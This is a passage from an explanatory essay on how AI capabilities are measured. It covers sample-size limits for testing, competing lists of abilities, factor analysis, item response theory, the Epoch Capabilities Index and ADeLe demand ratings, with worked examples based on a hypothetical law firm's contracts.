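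Even the 53% is generous, because it includes papers that offered only an argument that their design came closer to what users want. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out the private tests that AI companies run on their own models, which could be better or worse.

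### What a finite test can establish

After defining an ability well, evaluators still have to decide how many items a test needs. Wu and colleagues show that this number depends heavily on whether the claim is about an average or every single case.

Suppose the firm has 20 offices and wants to estimate the model's error rate in each one, with every estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Testing each of m offices separately takes on the order of m log(m/δ)/ε² items. If the offices have nothing in common, every method needs at least on the order of m/ε² items, because results from one office carry no information about another.

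Most offices, however, handle the same types of contract in different proportions, so the firm can draw one shared sample and reweight it. Say that office A's work is 80% leases and 20% loans, office B's is the reverse, and the shared sample is half and half. To estimate the error rate in office A, the firm multiplies each lease result by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each loan result by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, then takes the average. If the model misreads 5% of leases and 10% of loans, the expected result is

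0.5 × 1.6 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% = 6%

which is office A's true error rate. With the weights swapped, the same sample gives 9% for office B.

Reweighting makes estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted items can dominate the average. Wu and colleagues measure this cost with a quantity called the χ²-radius:

V = min over q of [max over i of χ²(pᵢ‖q)], where χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

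Here pᵢ is the mix of contracts in office i, q is the mix in the shared sample, and z runs over the types of contract. V is 0 if every office has the same mix, and it grows as the mixes diverge. For offices A and B, the best shared sample is half and half, and V is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36. The number of items that suffices for all the offices is

n = O((1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε²)

where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. If the mixes of all 20 offices lie between those of A and B, V stays at 0.36. Ignoring constants, the shared sample then needs 1.36/20, or about 7%, of the items that separate tests would need. If each office handled a type of contract that no other office touched, 1 + V would equal 20 and the saving would disappear.

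Wu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for methods that draw a shared sample in this way, provided that no office sees certain contracts vastly more often than the sample includes them. So the overlap between environments governs how large the sample must be. But the evaluator has to know each environment's mix. The firm can count its own contracts, whereas the developer of a generalist model doesn't know what users will ask next year. The developer would have to allow for a very wide range of mixes, and V could become very large.

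An average is also the wrong measure for some claims. Someone who says a model can add usually means that it gets every sum right. A model that is wrong on 1 task in 10,000 will pass 1,000 random tests without an error about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). The evaluator would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A firm that checks a few hundred contracts a year might never notice this error rate, but a payment system that processes a million contracts would make about 100 mistakes.

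One might hope to do better by choosing the tests cleverly, with each test depending on the results so far. Wu and colleagues prove that this doesn't work in general for black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Consider all 2ⁿ inputs that n binary digits can represent, and let C(f) be the number that model f gets wrong. Suppose the evaluator can run T tests and wants to estimate C(f) to within M errors. If

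T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

then no procedure can succeed with probability of at least 2/3 for every model in the class they study.

The proof compares a perfect model with a model that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. The chance that any of the T tests lands in the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is at most 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4, the evaluator sees only correct answers from the faulty model, just as it would from the perfect one. The true error counts are 0 and 2M + 1, so any estimate must be off by more than M for one of the two models. If both models are equally likely, the evaluator fails at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 of the time, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

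Addition shows how many errors a test can miss. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to pick two whole numbers below 2²⁰, or roughly a million. By the same argument, an evaluator who tests a million of these sums can miss a block of 270,000 wrong answers at least three times in four.

The theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. It applies even to small circuits, because a fault confined to one block of inputs takes few gates to build. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, including the transformers behind today's language models, but have not proved them. The theorem is also about the worst placement of errors. Real models' errors often cluster in recognisable places, as they did in the prompt families of Humanity's First Exam, and an evaluator who knows where to look can do much better than in that worst case.

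Wu and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model computes whether the number of 1s among certain digits of its input is odd or even, and only needs to check that it uses the right digits. A model that uses the wrong digits gives wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it 99.9% of the time. Language models do not behave this regularly, but an evaluator with good reason to think that a model's failures begin above a certain maze width can still learn more from a few mazes near that width than from thousands of random ones. This is the practical reason to describe abilities that explain a model's results as well as summarise them.

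### Three lists of abilities

The firm can define an ability for each job, but researchers and governments want to compare models across many jobs, so they need a shared list of abilities. Three recent lists start from human abilities but differ in what they include and in their scoring methods.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, base their definition of general intelligence on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists derived CHC from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*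 (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are mainly physical or sensory, such as smell and touch.

"A Definition of AGI" defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A human grader tries the model on tasks of each kind and decides whether it can do them. One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

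| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most useful finding is that neither model could store new information from one session to the next, which the totals do not show. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still be seriously impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

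The total also depends on the rule for combining the scores. Adding them gives GPT-5 57%, but lets strength in mathematics make up for missing memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequate ability in every domain, and varies an exponent that controls how the scores combine. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 0% because at least one of its scores is zero. Which total is appropriate depends on whether the report is meant to measure overall ability across the domains or adequate ability in every one.

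CHC theory doesn't settle this choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the results and decide what counts as a pass. How the list divides abilities also affects the weights. The 16-ability version treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues score them separately, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total score.

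*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

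Burnell and colleagues would compare each system with people, rather than rely on a grader's judgement as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same private tasks under the same conditions, and an independent party would audit the results. The system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. This avoids deciding what "well-educated" means, but a percentile depends on how much people differ as well as on how good the system is. If 95% of people make no mistakes on an easy counting task, a system that makes one mistake ranks below nearly everyone.

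The framework has not yet produced a measurement of a real system. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In a blog post with the same title, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle competition to build such tests.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, designed its list for policymakers and published it in 2025 after five years of work with more than 50 experts. Its nine scales cover the human abilities that jobs require: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to full equivalence with people. According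 to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, experts assign the levels using benchmarks and competitions where these exist, and otherwise use their own judgement.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, which describes AI as of November 2024, rates AI at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 on every other scale. The range is narrow partly because the experts placed what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it couldn't do at the upper ones. The ratings predate most of the models that reason at length before answering, so they are a poor guide to AI today. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026.

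The OECD ratings don't describe any single system either. According to OECD's *From PISA to AI*, language models set the top rating for language, but the game-playing program AlphaZero set it for creativity. On problem solving, older systems that follow explicit logical rules reached level 2, while language models were at level 1. The scales therefore show what some AI can do in each area, but someone choosing a model needs to know what one system can do in all of them. The OECD's later work, *The OECD AI exposure measure*, compares the nine ratings with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI may affect. An occupation that needs both language and problem solving may look closer to automation than it is if no single system has both abilities.

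The three lists differ on what counts as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. The OECD has a scale for creativity, which Burnell and colleagues consider too subjective to measure objectively on its own. The OECD also has a scale for robots' handling of objects, which is not in the CHC-based list. None of the three groups has shown that its categories predict how well AI systems will do at real work better than the other groups' categories do.

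### Whether human abilities carry over to machines

Psychologists chose their tests because the scores were informative about people, but the same scores may mean something else for a machine. Repeating a list of digits is a common test of working memory, and most people struggle beyond about seven. A language model can copy hundreds of digits because the list stays in its prompt while it writes. We might expect a person with such an exceptional memory to keep track of the obligations in a complicated lease, but the model's score doesn't show that it can. Low scores can also be misleading. Models have had trouble counting the letters in a word, which Burnell and colleagues attribute to models receiving text in chunks instead of as separate letters.

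A model can also pass a test by using a different ability from the one the test is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues call these substitutions "capability contortions". For example, a developer may paste an entire project into the prompt to make up for a model's lack of long-term memory, or connect a model to a search engine because it recalls facts unreliably. If a test of historical knowledge allows web searches, it measures how well the model searches. Burnell and colleagues suggest at least giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still doesn't make the test a measure of memory.

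Their main reply to this objection is that the framework concerns what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. That is enough for someone who only wants to report which tasks a system can do. But predicting results on other tasks requires that the tested and untested tasks draw on the same ability. Psychologists have decades of evidence that they do in people. Researchers have to gather that evidence again for AI systems, for example by checking whether models that score well on planning tests go on to complete more long projects. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers have yet to establish such links between the ten faculties and real-world performance.

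The case for starting with human categories is that the alternatives also need this evidence, and the human lists at least suggest where to look for gaps. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on storing new information in long-term memory, which someone testing only mathematics and general knowledge would have had little reason to check. But the lists leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop some that don't fit their categories, and point out that current systems already have abilities not found in people, such as generating images directly and perceiving with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light.

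### Intelligence or generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure the breadth of a model's performance. They separate three assumptions that evaluators often run together. Generality is the idea that a model should do well across many tasks. Stability is the idea that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the others. Realism is the idea that a hidden property called intelligence produces the results. They defend only generality, which they define as

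E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with t drawn from Q

where f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the distribution of tasks.

Part of their evidence is that a test of intelligence may not identify the models people find most useful. They compared results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found only a limited relationship. This is evidence against treating a puzzle score as a measure of general usefulness, but it is weaker evidence against measuring intelligence itself, because users' votes also reflect tone and style.

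Dhar and colleagues use a thought experiment about robots that play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer aims for good performance across all three sports and gets a versatile robot. Another trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. A third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds nothing that fits the conflicting demands of the three sports. Dhar and colleagues conclude that an engineer can pursue breadth without believing in either a fixed set of tasks or a hidden trait.

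The first difficulty with their proposal is choosing Q, the distribution of tasks. Three sports are easy to list, but a generalist model has no fixed population of tasks, and the choice of weights can decide which model ranks first. Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on n tasks tightens the guarantee about unseen ones by a factor of about √n, but this also assumes that the tested and unseen tasks come from the same Q. They sensibly ask for a diverse and representative sample at the time of testing, but the evaluator must still choose the tasks and their weights.

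Dhar and colleagues also argue that the average isn't enough. Two models can have the same average when one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. They would therefore plot each model's success against the difficulty of the tasks, h, and calculate the spread S of that curve:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the model's success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by success. They call 1/S a direct measure of generality, since a small spread S means the model succeeds on the easier tasks and its success rate then falls cleanly as difficulty rises.

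On its own, this measure can favour the weaker model. For example, if a maze's difficulty is its width, a model that solves every maze up to two squares wide, and none wider, has a spread of about 0.8, so 1/S is about 1.2. If the limit is ten squares instead, the spread is about 9.1 and 1/S is only 0.11. The second model scores lower, although its cutoff is just as sharp and it can solve every maze the first can and more. The spread is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the model can solve. Both measures also need a scale of difficulty, which legal work lacks.

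Their criticism applies most clearly to the idea of one trait that explains everything. "Solves mazes up to ten squares wide" is also a hidden property of a model, but it is specific enough that a result on a single wider maze could refute it. Dhar and colleagues' formal definition of realism also covers this kind of claim, because it allows the hidden property to be several numbers. Three numbers would always be enough for three sports, since they could be the robot's score at each. The numbers become useful when they are far fewer than the tasks and still predict results on tasks that the evaluator left out. Finding out whether such a set of numbers exists for language models requires data from many models and many tasks.

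## Estimating abilities from patterns across models and tests

Evaluators estimate models' abilities with two methods that psychologists have long used on people. Factor analysis identifies which scores rise and fall together and estimates a few hidden quantities that could account for the pattern. Item response theory puts models' abilities and questions' difficulty on the same scale.

### How correlated scores yield a common factor

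Suppose the law firm tests six models on three subjects and gets these percentages.

| Model | Law | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| C | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| F | 75 | 85 | 80 |

Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, and every pair of subjects has a correlation of 0.94. The simplest explanation is that each model m has one general ability g, which each test t reflects to some degree:

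zₘₜ = λₜgₘ + eₘₜ

Here z is the model's score, measured in standard deviations from the test's average, and λ, the loading, is the correlation between the test and the general ability. The remainder e is the part of the score specific to that model on that test. If the remainders on different tests are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three loadings of 0.97 fit the table, since 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94. The general ability then explains 0.97², or 94%, of the variance in the scores, so one number per model can replace three scores with little loss of information.

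Three tests are too few to show much, because a single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Ten tests have 45 correlations, which a single factor has to reproduce with only ten loadings. If it can't, the researcher tries two or three factors. Parallel analysis is a common way to decide when to stop adding factors. It repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in the random numbers. The researcher then chooses a name for each factor, such as "reasoning", based on which tests have high loadings on it.

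### One factor, two or three

Researchers who analysed language models in this way came to different conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM suite. They found three factors, comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next words of a text), which together explained 82% of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability. However, the study had barely more models than tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a measure of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, also produced three factors.

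A few months later, Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reported only one factor. The main sample was far larger, with 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and 22 subtests, most of them parts of MMLU. A single factor explained 85% of the variance, both in this sample and in a second one of 88 models on ten language tasks from another leaderboard. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor in the larger sample, but Ilić rejected it because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and raised the explained variance only to 87%.

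A later version of the study tested whether 591 models showed four separate abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, and they did not. The best description was a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, plus a weaker factor that combined knowledge and reading. In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variance.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, found something in between. Greg Burnham used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The data covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its non-negligible weights were positive. The second was barely larger than chance would produce.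 Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software and carrying out office tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

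The conflict is smaller than the counts suggest, because the three factors from 2023 also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of tests. HELM's four tests of language modelling formed the language modelling factor. Ilić's tests included nothing similar, so that factor could not appear. The *ADELE technical blog*, which presents a rival method described in the next section, also attributes the conflicting results partly to narrow coverage. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and the studies of language models had no equivalent.

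### Item response theory

Most factor analyses of models start from total scores, which treat every question in a test alike. Item response theory works with single questions, and this lets evaluators compare models that took different tests. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.
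- a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

If two items each have a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance of success on the one of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance on the one of difficulty 2. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, so a right or wrong answer would be weaker evidence of the model's ability.

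These values aren't known in advance, so the evaluator collects right and wrong answers from many models, and a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those answers most probable. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) contrasts this with averaging the scores, which ignores how hard each item is and cannot predict results on unseen tasks. With item response theory, the evaluator can put a model's θ and an item's a and b into the formula to predict the model's chance of success on that item, even if the model has never attempted it.

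Shared items connect different tests. Suppose the firm tested model X in January on questions with difficulty 0, and X scored 73%. In June it tests model Y on a harder set, and Y scores 50%. The firm also gives Y some of the January questions, and Y scores 88% on those. If every item has a discrimination of 1, X's January score implies an ability of 1 and Y's score on the January questions implies an ability of 2, so Y is the better model despite its lower score in June. Since Y got half of the June questions right, their difficulty must also be 2, and the formula predicts that X would score 27% on them. A third model that took both tests could provide the same connection, and a chain of such overlaps can link models that have no items in common.

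The comparison depends on the shared items. If the January questions had leaked into Y's training data, its 88% would partly reflect memory, and the firm would overestimate both Y's ability and the difficulty of the June questions. The formula also assumes that success on every item depends on the same ability and that, once we know a model's ability, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, such as DROP, violate the second assumption.

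Knowing the items' difficulties also lets testers use fewer items. Each item adds a²P(1 − P) to a total called information, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that total. The term is largest when P is 50%, so the most useful items are those the model has an even chance of answering correctly. A standard error of 0.2 requires a total of 25. With a discrimination of 1.5, that takes about 45 items whose difficulty matches the model's ability, but about 1,020 items that are three units too easy. The model would get about 99% of those easy items right even if its ability were slightly higher or lower, so each one adds little information. In adaptive testing, a program starts with a medium item, chooses a harder one after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, and stops when the standard error is small enough.

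Before adaptive testing can save any work, many models must answer the whole pool of items so that the evaluator can estimate how difficult each one is. The method also assumes that difficulty alone determines where a model fails. Wu and colleagues proved that clever test selection doesn't help in general, but their proof concerns models with no such regularity. If a model misreads one unusual type of easy contract, an adaptive test will probably never include a contract of that type.

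### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of these ideas for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's funding. They used the same formula but put whole benchmarks in place of single items:

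score(m, b) = 1/(1 + exp(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)))

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is shallow if its questions vary widely in difficulty. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The researchers fitted C, D and α by minimising the squared differences between the predicted and real scores. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so they had to choose a zero point and used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test.

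By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, and the rest from public leaderboards and the models' developers. Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also takes each model's best result across settings, such as the time allowed for reasoning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer, Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

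WeirdML and ARC-AGI illustrate the effect of the slope, because they have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with abilities near 145.4, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range of abilities.

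The index is most useful for tracking progress over years, because single benchmarks saturate too quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The index is less useful for choosing among the leading models. In the same data, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of one another, and the 90% interval for each was about 6 points wide.

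Ho and colleagues also tried using the index to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months if the acceleration affected all models and the data were only moderately noisy. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

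### How the choice of models and tests shapes the result

Among the firm's three stronger models, D, E and F, every pair of subjects has a correlation of −0.5. D is the best at law and the worst at coding, for example. No single factor can produce three negative correlations, because at least two of the three loadings must have the same sign, which makes their product positive. The general ability that explained 94% of the variance came entirely from the gap between the weak models and the strong ones, so it can't help the firm choose among the strong ones.

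Real samples have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with sparse data spread over many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Ilić's leaderboard also included many fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama. These models share most of their training, so 1,232 of them provide much less independent information than 1,232 unrelated models would.

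These methods work from differences between models, so they can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new information in long-term memory, and a factor analysis of models like them would not reveal that gap. Ordinary data cleaning can have the same effect. Ilić's study began with 60 subtests and kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above chance. Its general factor therefore describes only subjects in which the great majority of the models already did better than chance.

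The index has a version of this problem because of its benchmarks. Its general pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 to produce a separate cyber score. Separate scores for mathematics and software show how much a model's position depends on the tests. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 would rise in the general index if Epoch included more mathematics. Scores also depend on how benchmarks are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

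Anthropic uses its own version of the index to check whether its progress is accelerating. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different but equally reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. The company used hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, but most of them were too easy for the new model, which left its score uncertain. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the company placed the break between the two periods.

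Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and found the change in pace relatively stable. It also recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the spread. By this method, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 in July 2026, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. The interval reflects how much the score depends on which of the company's own benchmarks are included, but not how the score might change with kinds of tests the company hasn't built.

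Epoch's main defence of using a single number is that it predicts a great deal. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explains an average of 81% of the variation among models. But those scores were also used in the fit, so this is weaker evidence than correctly predicting scores on a benchmark that was left out. A better test used time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks a model can complete. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and used the rest for validation. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Epoch has since added time horizons to the index, so later agreement between the two won't be independent support.

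Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and accepts that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It also acknowledges that developers can train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. To limit selective reporting by developers, it runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. These are good responses to the concern that the scores are biased, but they don't explain why the scores move together, which determines how far anyone can extrapolate from them.

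Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either. The difference would matter if the law firm wanted to use a model for patent licences, which no benchmark covers. A high index score is good evidence that the model can handle them in the deep world, but in the contingent world the model's ability depends on whether the developer trained it for that kind of work. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what the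 models were trained on.

Claims about the speed of progress raise a separate problem. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) replies in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. The scores alone can't settle this, because the formula gives the same predictions on a different scale. If we replace each ability θ with T = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with B = exp(b), the chance of success becomes Tᵃ/(Tᵃ + Bᵃ), and every prediction stays the same. But a model series that gains one unit of θ a year now improves exponentially in T. The order of the models doesn't change, so the index can still support the claim that one model is more capable than another, but the claim that progress has doubled in speed also depends on the choice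 of scale.

### These methods still need scored answers

Factor analysis and item response theory both start from a table of scores, so someone must already have established which answers were right. The methods can still help find mistakes in an answer key. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones do, its estimated discrimination will be negative, and a wrong label is one likely reason. But the item may also be correctly labelled and mislead strong models, and only a person or program able to check the answer can tell which is the case. The later version of Ilić's study dropped some items on which better models did no better than others, which removes both mislabelled items and correctly labelled ones that mislead strong models.

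Epoch could correct for errors in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, only because a review had found faults in 43% of the problems in the main part of the test's first version. The table of scores would have no entries for the 4,800 contract summaries that the law firm's senior lawyer has no time to mark.

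## Estimating abilities from the demands of each task

Nobody has marked those 4,800 summaries, but a lawyer can look at the contracts behind them and judge how hard each one is to summarise. A 60-page loan agreement with four amendments requires closer attention than a two-page lease, whatever the right summary is. Evaluators can rate how much of each ability an item requires, which is the item's demand level, and then find the level at which a model starts to fail. They can use a maze's width as its demand level, but they have to construct a scale for legal work.

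The most developed version of this approach is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published the following year.

### Rubrics and ratings

ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge, including applied sciences, which here include law and medicine. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books, in tests or online, so a low rating is a sign of possible contamination. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete the item. For example,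 ten easy sums marked as one question have more volume than a single sum but require no more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5+" and gives three example items for each level. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from "all A are B, some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to the human population, so that a group of 10ˡ people should have about a 95% chance of including someone who answers a level l item correctly. By that standard, about 26% of people could answer a level 1 item, 0.3% a level 3 item and 3 in 100,000 a level 5 item.

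The levels can't match this standard exactly. The 2025 paper suggests level 4 for the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Most schoolchildren pass that test, but by this standard only 3 people in 10,000 should be able to answer a level 4 item. Level 4 on one scale may be much harder than level 4 on another, so evaluators should be careful about comparing a model's scores across scales.

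Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the items. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. They then settled their differences by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their ratings after seeing everyone else's. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86. The 2025 paper describes this figure as the same index in one place and as a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rank correlation would stay high even if GPT-4o rated every item one level too high.

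### Auditing benchmarks

Demand levels can show what a benchmark tests before any model takes it. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the ratings indicated. SciBench, a set of science and mathematics problems, had the highest validity score, 40%. Nine benchmarks scored 0%, including questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

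The team gives no formula for the score, but every figure equals the number of abilities both claimed for a benchmark and measured by it, divided by the number claimed, measured or both. Of the five abilities listed for SciBench, two are both claimed and measured, which gives 40%. Measuring unclaimed abilities lowers the score, so a benchmark that measures the one ability claimed for it and one other would score only 50%.

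A score of 0% means that none of the claimed abilities counted as measured, which can happen even if every item requires them. Zhou and colleagues also want a benchmark to include items across a wide range of demand levels. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about dates and durations, has items in only a narrow band, so it can't distinguish between two models whose abilities are both above that band or both below it. The items from a Chinese civil service exam, which their designers claimed test logical reasoning, also require considerable ability on nearly every other scale. The audit is good evidence that a single benchmark score usually mixes several abilities, but it doesn't show that a score on the LSAT is unrelated to legal work.

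### From ratings to ability scores

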